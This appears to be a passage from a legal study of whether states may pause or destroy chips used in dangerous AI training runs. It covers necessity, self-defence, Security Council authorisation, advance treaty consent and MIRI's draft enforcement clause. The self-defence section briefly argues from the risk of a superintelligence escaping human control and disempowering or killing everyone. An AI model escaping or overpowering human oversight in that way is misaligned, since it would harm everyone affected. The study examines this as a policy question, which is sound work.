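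Part of the dispute concerns peremptory norms, since necessity cannot excuse the breach of one. Schaller considers the whole prohibition on force peremptory. Arimatsu and Schmitt say only the ban on aggression is, because a peremptory norm allows no exceptions and states may use force in self-defence. Even if Arimatsu and Schmitt are right, the International Law Commission did not intend Article 25 to cover conduct that other rules already regulate, and it gives the rules on force as an example.

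The precedents do not help A much. In 1967 Britain bombed the *Torrey Canyon*, a Liberian tanker that had run aground outside British waters and was leaking oil towards the coast. No state protested, but the target was a wreck at sea and Britain offered no legal justification. Belgium invoked necessity for its military intervention in the Congo in 1960, but the Security Council debated the intervention, not the plea as such. A should therefore assume that necessity could excuse pausing D's run but not destroying its chips, just as countermeasures could not excuse destroying B's.

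### Must A pay for the damage?

Even if the plea succeeds, A may have to compensate D for material loss. Article 27 leaves that question open. The International Law Commission explains that without compensation, A could shift the cost of protecting itself onto an innocent state. The Commission left A and the affected states to agree on the amount. In *Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros*, Hungary accepted that it would owe Czechoslovakia compensation even if its plea succeeded.

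This compensation is narrower than the reparation a state owes for a wrongful act. For a ten-day halt like the one in the earlier example, A might have to cover the developer's $72 million loss, but it would not owe D an apology. The case for compensating D is stronger than it would be for B after B had broken the agreement, because D made no promise that it broke.

A's obligations to D revive as soon as the necessity ends. If D takes control of the project and makes it safe, A must leave the data centre alone, even if A would prefer to keep a rival's best chips idle.

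After the *Torrey Canyon* disaster, states concluded a convention on emergency action against oil spills at sea. It requires a state to consult those affected, notify them of its measures and weigh the damage they may cause. It also provides for compensation and the settlement of disputes. Schaller proposes similar procedures for cyber emergencies. D might join such an agreement for AI even if it rejected a cap on training, because the agreement would also limit what A could do to D.

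## Could stopping a dangerous AI project count as self-defence?

Self-defence is the only legal ground on which State A could decide by itself to destroy the chips used in a dangerous AI project. The right does not depend on the treaty, so A could in principle invoke it against State D as well as State B, and B's breach of the cap does not trigger it.

### What does Article 51 require?

Article 51 of the UN Charter preserves an "inherent right" of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". C could also use force in collective self-defence of A if A asked for help. The state that claims self-defence must prove the attack. In *Oil Platforms*, the United States failed partly because it could not prove that Iran was responsible for the missile that damaged a US-flagged tanker or the mine that damaged a US warship.

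Under customary law, the response must also be necessary and proportionate. Just Security's *An Unserious Justification for an Unnecessary War* (2026) explains that force is necessary only if peaceful alternatives, including diplomacy, are unavailable or exhausted. Proportionality limits the defending state to the force it needs to stop the attack.

Finally, A must report its measures to the Security Council immediately, which states usually do by letter. In *Nicaragua*, the International Court of Justice said that a failure to report may suggest that a state did not believe it was acting in self-defence. Covert sabotage is hard to reconcile with this duty. If A secretly destroyed chips and let the developer blame a fault, A would weaken any later claim of self-defence.

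### How early may a state act?

In 1837 a British force crossed the Niagara River and destroyed the *Caroline*, an American steamboat that was supplying rebels in Canada. Daniel Webster, the US secretary of state, later insisted that Britain show a need for self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". Lawyers still use his formula to decide when a state may strike first.

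The Charter mentions only an attack that "occurs", and some states take this literally. Others, including the United States and Britain, also allow force against an imminent attack. In *Reconceptualising the right of self-defence against 'imminent' armed attacks*, O'Meara (2022) calls the question unsettled. He notes that imminence traditionally means closeness in time, and argues that without an agreed definition it is practically impossible to assess whether such force is lawful.

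The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* reports under Rule 73 that most of its experts rejected a test based only on how soon an attack would come. They would let a state act in its "last window of opportunity", when the attacker is clearly committed to an armed attack and the victim would otherwise lose its chance to defend itself effectively. Daniel Bethlehem, a former legal adviser to the British Foreign Office, proposed a similar approach, quoted in the legal journal *JUSTICE*. His factors include the probability of the attack, its likely scale, and whether there will be other chances to stop it with less harm.

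Both approaches relax the timing requirement, but they still require an attack that somebody is going to carry out. The *Manual* illustrates this with hidden code. An attack is imminent if B plants code in A's power grid that will go off by itself under conditions that are likely to occur. If B plants code that it could trigger remotely one day, it has only acquired a capability, and no attack is imminent until B decides to use it.

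Using force to stop a rival from acquiring a capability is called preventive self-defence, and the prevailing view is that it is unlawful. In a 2005 case between the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Uganda, the International Court of Justice said that Article 51 does not let a state use force to protect "perceived security interests" beyond the article's strict limits. According to Just Security, the US government has never adopted this theory. Even for the 2003 invasion of Iraq, its legal argument was that Iraq had broken a Security Council ceasefire resolution.

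| What B has done | May A use force in self-defence? |
|---|---|
| Used a model to cause deadly failures in A's power grid | Yes, if the attack is grave enough |
| Ordered such an attack for tomorrow | Yes on the American and British view, no on a literal reading of Article 51 |
| Committed itself to an attack at an unknown date, while A is about to lose its only chance to prevent it | Disputed, but most of the *Tallinn Manual*'s experts would say yes |
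| Started training a model that could make such an attack possible | No, on the prevailing view |

### Is building superintelligence an armed attack?

The argument that a dangerous AI project is an armed attack, or makes one imminent, rests on what might happen if a superintelligence (an AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks) escaped human control. If it disempowered or killed everyone, no state could defend itself afterwards. A right to self-defence that began only when the harm began would then be useless, so the last window of opportunity to act might close while the model was still in training.

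Expert opinion gives this argument some force. Scher and colleagues write that many experts put the chance of human extinction from future AI at around 10 per cent. They cite a 2023 survey in which 38 per cent of respondents from leading AI conferences saw at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI comes to outperform humans at every task. *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that once AI systems can do AI research by themselves, progress may be too fast for a rival to notice and respond, so waiting until then leaves almost no margin for error.

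A could also cite the International Court of Justice's 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, in which the Court could not decide whether using them would be unlawful in an extreme case of self-defence, with a state's survival at stake. But that passage concerns which weapons a state may use once it has a right of self-defence, not whether a threat to its survival creates that right.

The most serious objection is that nobody has decided to attack. B's developer probably expects to sell a useful product, and B's government may expect the same. The best analogy A could draw is between the training run and the code that goes off by itself, since an uncontrollable model might do harm without any further human decision. The analogy is incomplete because whoever plants such code means to harm the victim, and the experts also required that the conditions for triggering it be likely to occur.

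B could add that it does not intend any harm, because an uncontrolled model would threaten B's own people too. *Oil Platforms* supports this to some extent, since the Court considered whether Iran had aimed its alleged attacks specifically at the United States. But if an escaped model were already causing mass deaths in A, B's lack of intent might not defeat A's claim, since most of the *Tallinn Manual*'s experts looked only at scale and effects. A would still have to link the model's actions to B, or rely on the disputed view that self-defence also covers attacks for which no state is responsible.

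The probability is also disputed. Even if 10 per cent is right, nine out of ten such projects would not have caused the catastrophe A was trying to prevent. MIRI's essay describes profound uncertainty about the chance of losing control, and warns that this uncertainty could encourage worst-case thinking and pre-emptive risk-taking. The argument also applies to every country that builds such systems. If A's companies were training similar models, D could claim the same right to bomb data centres in A.

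In their summary for the Lieber Institute, Corn and Jensen conclude that China's AI development is "extremely unlikely" to amount to an imminent armed attack on the United States. They were considering strategic competition, not a system that might escape control, so their conclusion counts more strongly against a self-defence claim based on the military balance than against one based on the risk of extinction. But both claims would require an actual or imminent attack.

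A would have a much better claim if it had evidence that B had decided to attack. Suppose A obtains a copy of an order from B's president to use the new model to disable A's nuclear forces as soon as training ends. The data centre would then be part of an attack B had committed to. If A could not reliably stop the attack later, the last-window view might allow it to destroy the chips during training. A forbidden training run alone does not show such a decision, even if B concealed the run. The draft by Scher and colleagues also appeals to Article 51, but the ordinary conditions for self-defence would still apply.

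### What happened after attacks on nuclear programmes?

Attacks on nuclear programmes are the closest state practice to stopping a dangerous AI project, because the attackers wanted to stop a dangerous technology before a rival could use it. Stuxnet was a covert attack of this kind, and no state offered a legal justification for it. We can learn more about how governments understand self-defence from the open attacks.

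On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a reactor Iraq was building near Baghdad. Israel claimed self-defence, saying that Iraq wanted nuclear bombs to use against it. It also said it had to act before the reactor started operating, because a later strike would have spread radioactive material over Baghdad.

The UN Security Council voted 15 to 0 to condemn the attack in *Resolution 487 (1981)*, which called it a "clear violation" of the Charter and said that Iraq was entitled to redress. It also stressed that Iraq belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty and that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had found Iraq's safeguards satisfactory. On this point, A could argue that its case is different, because B has broken its treaty.

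The American vote supports a ban on preventive force less clearly than it appears to. Jeane Kirkpatrick, the US ambassador, told the Council that her government's judgement rested solely on Israel's failure to exhaust peaceful means. But the United States went further in another statement, quoted in Just Security's *On the State Department Memorandum*, saying that a state's military capacity to injure or even destroy another was not in itself a sufficient basis for defensive force.

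By contrast, few governments protested when Israel bombed a building at Al Kibar in eastern Syria in September 2007, and the Council did not condemn Israel. The United States later said the building was a secret reactor built with North Korean help, and in 2011 the IAEA concluded that it was very likely a reactor. Syria denied having one. Israel made no legal claim at the time and did not publicly acknowledge the strike until 2018.

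This silence is weak evidence of a legal right to strike hidden projects that break a treaty, though it might suggest that states tolerate such strikes, which would help A. Israel had claimed no right for other states to accept or reject, Syria had its own reasons to avoid attention, and many Arab governments disliked the Syrian regime.

Israel did make a legal claim when it attacked Iran's nuclear and missile programmes on 13 June 2025. The facts were also closer to those in A's case, because the IAEA's board had found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations the day before. In Danon and Sa’ar's *Identical letters dated 17 June 2025 from the Permanent Representative of Israel* (2025), Israel called the operation its "last window of opportunity" to stop Iran from acquiring nuclear weapons. It also cited an ongoing armed conflict, including the hundreds of missiles Iran had fired at it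 in 2024.

The United States bombed three Iranian nuclear sites on 22 June 2025. The US Mission to the United Nations justified the strikes as collective self-defence of Israel (*Letter dated 27 June 2025 from the Chargé d’affaires a.i.*, 2025), so the American claim largely depended on the Israeli one. American intelligence had concluded earlier that year that Iran had not decided to build a bomb and was at least a year from fitting one to a missile.

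At the Security Council, China, Russia, Pakistan, Algeria, Iraq and Sierra Leone doubted or denied that the American strikes were lawful, and only Israel clearly supported them. UN human rights experts quoted in the International Bar Association's *Airstrikes on Iran* found no evidence that Iran intended an imminent nuclear attack. But the lawyer Michael Schmitt was open to treating Israel's operation as lawful anticipatory self-defence, according to Just Security's *The International Community at a Crossroads Over Iran* (2026). The article rejects the claim of imminence, but accepts that Israel was responding to an ongoing attack by Iran-backed armed groups.

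### Did the 2026 war change the law?

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran again, on a much larger scale. The United States claimed individual and collective self-defence in its UN mission's *Letter dated 10 March 2026 from the Permanent Representative* (2026). It said any assessment of imminence had to account for decades of Iranian conduct and the danger of Iran having nuclear weapons and ballistic missiles.

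In April the US State Department's *Operation Epic Fury and International Law* (2026) described the war as "only the latest round of an ongoing international armed conflict". On this theory, the United States did not have to show a new attack or reassess necessity and proportionality.

Just Security objects that the State Department confused two bodies of law. The rules on conduct in war can apply after the capture of a single soldier, but they do not decide whether a state was entitled to start fighting. Russia and Ukraine were already in an armed conflict before Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022, but that did not make the invasion lawful. President Trump had also announced an "Official END" to the 2025 fighting.

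Most international lawyers who commented thought the 2026 operation against Iran was unlawful, and Schmitt no longer saw a case for anticipatory self-defence. A minority disagreed. *Three independent justifications for the U.S./Israeli operations against Iran* (2026), for example, argues that the operation was lawful.

Governments were more forgiving than the lawyers. Just Security's *International Reactions to Military Strikes on Iran* (2026) reports that Canada and Australia supported the American action, while Britain, France and Germany at first said only that they had not taken part. France later criticised the action's legality, Spain and Italy called it unlawful, and China and Russia condemned it. Belgium's foreign minister said the operation did not comply with international law but was justified for global security.

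The Belgian position treats the operation as a violation that a government may have good reasons to tolerate, which shows why political support does not necessarily change the law. The Just Security article compares this position to the "illegal but legitimate" defence of NATO's 1999 intervention in Kosovo. It also finds signs of the older idea of a right of self-preservation, which would let a state act outside the normal rules when its existence is in danger. The article describes this idea as highly problematic because any state could abuse it.

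A government that feared extinction from AI would be drawn to a self-preservation argument, but even the United States and Israel used the language of Article 51 and relied heavily on past attacks by Iran and its allies. They did not claim that a dangerous programme was enough to justify force. If A and B are at peace, A has no past attacks to cite. It might expect some governments to excuse an attack on B's chips, but it could not point to a new rule that allowed one.

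The strikes also damaged the system for checking Iran's compliance. Opinio Juris' *Jus ad Bellum Under Strain* (2025) reports that after the 2025 attacks, inspectors could no longer account for about 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. In July 2026, according to Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026), the UN's political affairs chief told the Security Council of a "lost continuity of knowledge" about Iran's programme. If A bombed a data centre, B might likewise expel inspectors and move its remaining chips to places A could not find.

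Fighting and diplomacy over the programme continued. President Trump told Congress in May that hostilities had ended, but in July Iran complained to the Security Council of a US missile strike on its Darkhovin nuclear plant, according to the Iranian state broadcaster PressTV (*Iran urges UN Security Council to condemn US attack*, 2026). On 1 December the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, called the US decision to attack Iran a "clear miscalculation" (Massoud, *US decision to attack Iran a 'clear miscalculation', says Guterres*, 2026).

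### What could the Security Council authorise?

Under Chapter VII of the Charter, the Security Council can act on a threat to the peace, even without a breach or an armed attack. It could therefore deal with a dangerous training run in D long before A had any right of self-defence.

Under Article 41 the Council can order measures short of force, such as trade sanctions or cutting communications. It could require B to stop the run and admit inspectors. In 1991 it ordered Iraq to accept the destruction of its chemical and biological weapons under international supervision. That order is a useful precedent for requiring a state to give up a dangerous technology.

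If such measures would be inadequate, Article 42 allows the Council to take action "by air, sea, or land forces". The drafters did not have cyber operations in mind, but the *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (Rule 76) states that the Council can authorise them, whether or not they amount to force. A resolution could authorise A to destroy the chips at one named site and set an expiry date for that authority. A would then not have to prove self-defence, but would have to stay within the resolution's terms.

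The obstacle is the veto, which B could use if it were a permanent member, because the Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain from some votes on peaceful settlement but not from votes under Chapter VII. An ally with a permanent seat could also veto the resolution, but if it abstained, the resolution could still pass.

An ally's position can also change. Russia and China voted for several rounds of sanctions on Iran between 2006 and 2010. In 2026 they vetoed the renewal of the expert panel that monitored sanctions on Iran, according to *General Assembly Weighs Russia-China Veto of Iran Sanctions Panel* (Mitchell, 2026).

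A 2015 resolution on Iran included an unusual way around the Security Council veto. After a complaint, UN sanctions would return automatically unless the Council voted to keep them lifted, so no permanent member could block their return. Britain, France and Germany used this "snapback" in 2025, but Russia and China rejected the result. Kossaify (2026) reported in *UN sanctions committee paralyzed as nuclear watchdog refers Iran to Security Council* that the committee was paralysed when the IAEA referred Iran to the Council in September 2026. The permanent members could adopt a similar rule for AI before any breach, but they would still need to cooperate for the sanctions to work.

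A veto in the Security Council does not change whether A has a right of self-defence. Article 51 lets a state defend itself until the Council has taken the necessary measures, so A keeps any right it already had. But if B's training run is not an armed attack and does not make one imminent, A has no more right to bomb the data centre after a veto than before. Some lawyers think states should have a wider right of self-defence when the Council is paralysed. The Just Security article sees some logic in this, but notes that the International Court of Justice has interpreted the right more and more narrowly.

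## Can states agree in advance to be sabotaged if they cheat?

The treaty in the running example has no enforcement clause, so State A has had to rely on general international law. Suppose instead that A, B and C had agreed when they signed that if one of them started a forbidden training run, the others could interfere with it. Such a clause could settle most of the doubts about countermeasures for operations short of force, but lawyers disagree about whether it would have any effect when an operation amounts to force.

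### Consent and special rules

One legal basis for such an agreement is consent. Under Article 20 of the Articles on State Responsibility, if state B validly consents to an act by state A, the act does not wrong B as long as it stays within the limits of that consent. The International Law Commission accepts that a state may consent in advance. If B had agreed in the treaty that other parties could pause any of its training runs that exceeded the cap, a pause by A would not violate B's sovereignty, and A would not have to defend it as a countermeasure.

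B must consent freely and clearly. A cannot presume that B would have agreed if asked, and fraud, corruption or coercion can invalidate B's consent. The person who consents for B must also have the authority to do so. For example, only an ambassador can let the host country's police into the embassy. A properly ratified treaty would normally meet these requirements, but a private understanding between two intelligence agencies might not.

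The limits of the consent are more likely to cause disputes. A state that lets foreign airliners cross its airspace has not agreed to military transports, and if B had agreed only to a pause, A could not delete the model. But an act can break a condition of the consent and still be covered by it. In the Commission's example, a visiting army that fails to pay rent for its bases commits a wrong but does not become an army of occupation. If the AI treaty required A to report each operation within 24 hours, it should therefore specify whether a late report would make the whole operation unlawful or only breach the duty to report.

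The other route is a special rule under Article 55. A's operation would still be a response to B's wrong, but the treaty would set the conditions. The special rule may replace the general law entirely or change only one point of it.

A treaty overrides a general rule of international law only if the two conflict or the parties have shown that they meant to exclude the rule. Covering the same subject is not enough. If the treaty said only that parties "may take cyber measures", a tribunal could decide that a party using them still had to give notice and act proportionately.

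An AI treaty could also restrict self-help by accident. The International Law Commission notes that a treaty can exclude countermeasures, for instance by requiring states to use a dispute system that must authorise any retaliation. If the AI treaty set up an enforcement panel without mentioning self-help, B could argue that A had given up its right to act alone.

### What could the treaty change?

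The parties could replace most of the ordinary conditions on countermeasures, as long as A's operation stayed below the level of force.

| Subject | General rule | What the treaty could provide |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | A must normally demand compliance and announce countermeasures first | No further notice once B has refused an inspection |
| Standing | Only an injured state has a recognised right to act | Only states that the parties have chosen for the task may act |
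| Reversibility | A must choose reversible measures as far as possible | A may pause a run, but may delete a model only after a second decision |
| Proof | A bears the risk if there was no breach | A may rely on an inspectors' finding, even if it turns out to be wrong |
| Who decides | A decides for itself, subject to later review | A panel or a vote of the parties must approve the operation |

The wording of the trigger would determine who pays for a mistake. If B consents to a pause of any run that "exceeds the cap", and the run turns out not to have exceeded it, A has acted outside the consent and owes B full reparation. If B consents to a pause of any run that "the inspectors find to exceed the cap", A is protected even if the inspectors were wrong, and B's company would bear the loss.

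States might accept the second version if the treaty also created a compensation fund. Suppose the inspectors act only on two independent alarms, which in the earlier example gave a 94 per cent chance of a forbidden run. About 6 in every 100 pauses would then stop a lawful run. Idling 100,000 chips for ten days costs about $72 million, so the fund would need an average of about $4.3 million per pause (0.06 × $72 million). That is a small amount for governments, and the promise of compensation might make the inspectors less afraid to act.

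The treaty could also rule out *force majeure* and necessity as excuses, so B could not defend a forbidden run by claiming it needed the model in an emergency.

Some limits would remain whatever the parties agreed. Wippman's *Military Intervention, Regional Organizations, and Host-State Consent* describes a general principle that a state may not authorise another to do what it could not lawfully do itself. B may order a company on its territory to stop a run, so it can allow A to stop it. But B may not arbitrarily endanger hospital patients, so it could not authorise A to do so by signing the agreement. B's consent also does not cover wrongs to State D.

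B might also leave the treaty after the others caught it cheating. Under the law of treaties, leaving does not cancel the consequences of an earlier breach, so A could still demand reparation. But unless the treaty provided otherwise, B's consent to sabotage would not cover runs that began after it left.

### Can a state consent to force before it happens?

A clause that allowed A to destroy chips would have to satisfy three rules. Under Article 53 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty is void if it conflicts with a peremptory norm when the parties conclude it. In such a case, Article 44(5) bars a court from striking out only the offending clause, so the cap on training would be void too.

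Under Article 103 of the UN Charter, members' obligations under the Charter prevail over those under any other agreement. A therefore could not rely on the AI treaty to use force that the Charter prohibits, though Article 103 would not make the treaty void. Under Article 26 of the Articles on State Responsibility, consent cannot excuse the breach of a peremptory norm.

All three rules matter only if the operation would violate the ban on force, and supporters of advance consent say it would not. States often invite foreign forces onto their territory, as Mali did with French troops. The International Law Association's committee on the use of force wrote in 2022 that nobody contests consent as a possible legal basis for such operations. On this view, an operation with consent does not violate the ban and so needs no excuse, just as a surgeon who operates on a willing patient does not commit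 assault.

James Crawford of the Commission took much the same view in 1999, writing that the ban on force contains an "intrinsic" element of consent. Supporters can add that a ratified treaty is a more careful form of consent than a telephone call from a president facing a coup. They can also argue that letting B withdraw its consent would be unfair, because the other parties limited their own AI projects partly in reliance on it and would have gained little if B could cancel it as soon as they caught B cheating.

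The opposing argument is that consent must be current, specific and revocable. By the time A attacks the data centre, B will almost certainly be objecting, so A will be using force against B's will. In 2005, in a case between the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Uganda, the International Court of Justice held that the Congo could withdraw its consent to Ugandan troops at any time and without formalities. A could reply that the Congo's consent was informal, whereas B consented in a binding treaty.

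The Institut de droit international, a society of senior international lawyers, rejected that distinction in a 2011 resolution on military assistance. Under the resolution, a state that has agreed by treaty to receive assistance must still request it in each case, and may withdraw its consent at any time. The resolution covers only help to a government facing unrest short of civil war, but the case for requiring fresh consent seems even stronger when force is used against the government's wishes.

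Crawford also distinguished consent that applies the ban on force, which may be valid, from consent that "displaces or excludes it entirely", which is not. Butchard objects in *Territorial Integrity, Political Independence, and Consent* that Crawford did not explain how to tell the two apart. He proposes an answer based on the wording of Article 2(4). A state can give up some protection of its own territory and political independence, because those rights belong to it. But it cannot consent to force inconsistent with the purposes of the United Nations, because that part of the ban does not depend on its sovereignty.

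The easiest case for A would be if B asked for help destroying chips it had already decided to scrap. The hardest would be a clause that let any party bomb any data centre on its own judgement for as long as the treaty lasted, which comes close to abolishing the ban on force between the parties. A clause limited to named sites, and to cases in which a panel had found a serious breach, would fall somewhere in between. Wippman listed advance consent to military intervention among the unresolved questions in 1996, and it remains unsettled.

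### What happened in Cyprus and the African Union?

Cyprus is the best-known test of advance consent. When it became independent in 1960, it signed a Treaty of Guarantee with Britain, Greece and Turkey. It promised to remain independent, not to unite with another country, and to respect its constitution, which divided power between Greek and Turkish Cypriots. Under Article IV, the three guarantors had to consult each other if anyone broke the treaty. If they could not act together, each reserved the right to take action "with the sole aim of re-establishing the state of affairs" created by the treaty.

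In July 1974 officers backed by Greece's military government overthrew the Cypriot president, Archbishop Makarios. Britain declined to intervene jointly with Turkey, and Turkey landed its own troops on 20 July, citing Article IV. Turkey's case was stronger than A's in some respects, because the coup was public and threatened exactly what the treaty protected.

On the day of the landing, the Security Council nevertheless demanded an immediate end to foreign military intervention. After a second Turkish offensive in August, it formally disapproved of the "unilateral military actions" against Cyprus. The Council did not decide whether Article IV was valid, so the episode does not prove that advance consent to force is impossible.

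The Cyprus case does show how much can go wrong with a vague clause. Article IV mentions "action" but not force, and Cyprus had argued for years that "action" could not include force without violating the UN Charter. Cypriot leaders also said they had accepted the treaty under pressure, as a condition of independence. Even if Article IV allowed the first landing, the later operations are hard to reconcile with its limits. Turkish forces took more than a third of the island and stayed, and Cyprus remained divided instead of returning to the arrangements of 1960.

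The African Union's Constitutive Act of 2000 is more precise. Article 4(h) gives the Union a right to intervene in a member state in response to war crimes, genocide or crimes against humanity. The Assembly of heads of state must decide by consensus or a two-thirds majority, so no neighbour can act alone on its own reading of the facts. The legal scholar Erika de Wet classes Article 4(h) and a similar West African provision as "ex ante pro-invasion" clauses, according to the University of Graz's *Neuer Aufsatz von Univ. Prof. de Wet*.

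Article 4(h) may conflict with the UN Charter, which requires regional organisations to get the Security Council's authorisation before they take enforcement action. The Union can act alone only if its members' advance consent means that an intervention is not enforcement. Otherwise it needs the Council's approval, which any permanent member could veto.

African governments have also been reluctant to use the power. In December 2015 the Union's Peace and Security Council approved a force of 5,000 troops for Burundi, where political violence had killed hundreds of people. It threatened to ask the Assembly to invoke Article 4(h) if Burundi refused the force. Burundi refused, and in January 2016 the Union's leaders decided not to send the troops without Burundi's consent.

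Neither example shows that states accept force based only on an old treaty clause when the current government objects. A should therefore treat such a clause as support for pausing B's run, not as permission to destroy B's chips.

### Trade retaliation and chemical weapons

Some treaties already provide for enforcement without force. In the WTO, a member that wins a case can ask for permission to retaliate, usually by raising tariffs, if the loser does not comply in time. The members grant permission unless all of them, including the winner, agree to refuse it, so the loser cannot block retaliation at this stage. The loser can ask arbitrators to check the amount of retaliation, which must be equivalent to the harm the winner has suffered.

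The arbitrators' cap can stop a state with a valid complaint from retaliating too much. In a dispute over European rules on banana imports, the United States had a valid complaint but asked to retaliate against $520 million of trade a year. In 1999 the arbitrators allowed $191.4 million. A might also overestimate its injury, especially if it feared a catastrophe. Arbitrators could not easily put a monetary value on that danger, but they could limit how long A may pause a run or how many chips it may affect.

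The WTO also shows that automatic retaliation is only as reliable as the finding it depends on. In December 2019 its Appellate Body lost the quorum it needed to hear cases, because the United States had blocked new appointments. A losing government could then keep a ruling from becoming binding by filing an appeal that nobody could hear, so the winner never reached the stage at which retaliation was automatic.

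The 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention relies on collective decisions. Under Article XII, the conference of all parties may suspend a state's rights under the Convention if the state fails to correct a problem after the treaty organisation's executive council asks it to. If the violation could seriously damage the treaty's purpose, the conference may recommend collective measures "in conformity with international law". It must refer especially grave cases to the UN General Assembly and Security Council.

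Syria was the main test. A Russian veto ended the UN's joint investigation of chemical attacks there in November 2017. The parties to the Convention then voted, over Russia's opposition, to let their own organisation identify those responsible. In 2020 its investigators concluded that the Syrian air force had used chemical weapons at Ltamenah in March 2017. The conference suspended Syria's voting rights in April 2021 by 87 votes to 15, with 34 abstentions. In 2023 it recommended tighter controls on chemical exports to Syria.

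The parties could still get an official finding of fact because they gave the investigation to a body without vetoes. But the first penalty came four years after the attack and was mild. Article XII would not help A justify sabotage either. Measures "in conformity with international law" are ones that states may already take, so recommending them creates no new right to interfere with a violator's computers.

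### The return of UN sanctions on Iran

The "snapback" of UN sanctions on Iran was much faster because it did not depend on an independent finding. Under Resolution 2231, which endorsed the Iran nuclear deal in 2015, a participant in the deal could notify the Security Council of what it believed was significant non-performance. The old sanctions would return 30 days later unless the Council voted to keep them lifted.

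In August 2020, the United States made the first attempt to trigger the Iran nuclear deal's "snapback" of UN sanctions, although it had left the deal in 2018. The attempt failed. Thirteen of the Security Council's fifteen members objected, mostly because they no longer considered the United States a participant, and they treated its notification as having no effect. An AI treaty with an automatic trigger should therefore say whether a party loses the right to use it by breaking or leaving the agreement.

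Britain, France and Germany were still participants when they gave notice on 28 August 2025. A resolution to keep the sanctions lifted got only four votes, and the sanctions returned on 27 September. They freeze Iranian assets abroad, stop arms deals and penalise work on ballistic missiles, according to the Associated Press's *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts to keep monitoring* (2026).

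Russia and China argued that the three European governments had broken the deal and had not properly used its dispute procedure. Russia also maintains that Resolution 2231 expired on 18 October 2025, leaving the Council with no legal basis for further action (Anadolu Agency, *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session*, 2026). The European governments reply that the old sanctions had returned three weeks earlier.

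A year later the sanctions were still formally in force but difficult to enforce. The Council had still not approved the UN secretary-general's proposed members for the panel of experts on the sanctions when Russia and China vetoed the panel's renewal in September 2026. France, Germany, Britain and the United States could get around the veto by setting up their own monitoring team, according to the Associated Press. States took a similar step after Russia ended the UN's monitoring of sanctions on North Korea in 2024.

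The snapback shows that an automatic trigger can prevent a veto from blocking a penalty, but cannot settle a dispute over whether a state invoked it properly. Parties to an AI treaty could reduce the risk of such a dispute by asking a standing panel to confirm that the notifying state had followed the procedure. The panel would have to work quickly, because in the earlier example 100,000 chips took 29 days to reach a hundred times the cap. Even a 30-day period that started with the run would end a day too late.

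A disputed trigger would also weaken sanctions more than sabotage. Sanctions depend on many governments applying them, so Iran suffers less if Russia and China refuse. State A could pause B's data centre by itself, whether or not anyone else accepted the trigger. But B could then call the pause an unexcused violation of its sovereignty and take countermeasures against A.

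## What would the one published draft clause achieve, and how could it be improved?

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) appears to be the only published AI treaty draft in which states authorise each other to sabotage a violator's projects. Other proposals rely on governments to police their own companies. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposes the same cap as the MIRI draft, 10^24 operations. Its treaty text, reproduced in a forum post of the same title, would have each state test an emergency plan for halting forbidden runs and report suspected projects to the UN Security Council. States would settle disputes by peaceful means, and none would gain a right to act inside another's territory.

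Governments have gone less far. The Council of Europe's convention on AI sets out no sanctions for governments that fail to comply, according to Computer Weekly's *UK and others sign first 'binding' treaty on AI and human rights*. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, from US members of Congress Sanders and Casar, would ban superintelligence at home and commit the United States to seeking agreements abroad, but it proposes no terms for them. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents, but it doesn't limit anyone's training (Wu, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*). MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes such channels as an early stage toward a full agreement.

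MIRI's draft exists in two versions. The earlier one, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, accompanied *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book on the dangers of superintelligence. It says its drafters are "not well-versed in international law" and offers the text as an illustration for experts to revise. Scher and colleagues published the second version in November 2025. The enforcement clause, Article XII, is almost the same in both, but a different body oversees it. The November version also replaces "shall" with the present tense, so "Parties shall minimize collateral harm" became "Parties minimize collateral harm". A court would probably still treat this as a duty, but the change gives a careless state room to dispute it.

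### When could a party act under Article XII?

Article XII recognises that superintelligence anywhere would threaten every party. It cites the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter and adds that self-defence "may require pre-emptive actions". If State B had signed this, it could hardly claim that a project to build superintelligence was harmless or no concern of State A's. But the parties cannot turn a training run into an armed attack by calling it a threat, because the Charter prevails over their agreement.

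The reference to self-defence could even hurt A. A does not need a right of self-defence to pause a run, and if it described a pause as self-defence, B could reply that A had admitted using force and must now prove an armed attack.

The precedents that Scher and colleagues cite do not fill this gap. Chapter VII of the Charter gives powers to the Security Council, not to individual states, and no government offered a legal justification for Stuxnet. They also mention Operation Desert Fox, the bombing of Iraq in 1998 after it obstructed weapons inspectors. The United States and Britain relied on earlier Security Council resolutions to justify the bombing, but Russia and China disputed their reading.

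The draft clause would let a party act on "credible evidence" that a state or other actor is pursuing superintelligence in violation of the agreement, or "imminently intends" to. This would change the law between the parties in A's favour. A could act before a breach, which the rules on countermeasures do not allow. A might also have a defence if its evidence was credible but wrong, because B would have agreed to let parties act on such evidence.

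However, the draft does not define "credible", and A judges its own evidence. In the earlier example, there was a 49 per cent chance after a single alarm that a data centre was hosting a forbidden run. A could call that evidence credible, and Article XII does not clearly rule this out.

A would also need evidence of B's purpose, because the activities must be "aimed at developing or deploying ASI" (artificial superintelligence). A company that exceeds the cap to build a better translation service does not have that aim. The If Anyone Builds It version deals with this by presuming the aim whenever unauthorised AI development breaks the limits on training. Other violations with this aim, such as forbidden research, can also justify Protective Actions. So can keeping more than 16 high-end chips, worth about $500,000, outside a declared facility, which means A could in principle fire a missile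 at a single room of computers.

Article XII describes Protective Actions as a last resort, so A should first try measures such as trade restrictions, asset freezes, visa bans or an appeal to the Security Council. This is stricter than the general law, which does not require a state to try sanctions before a countermeasure. But the draft makes an exception for "emergencies and time-sensitive situations", which would nearly always cover a run that can pass the cap in seven hours.

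### What could the party do, and what would follow?

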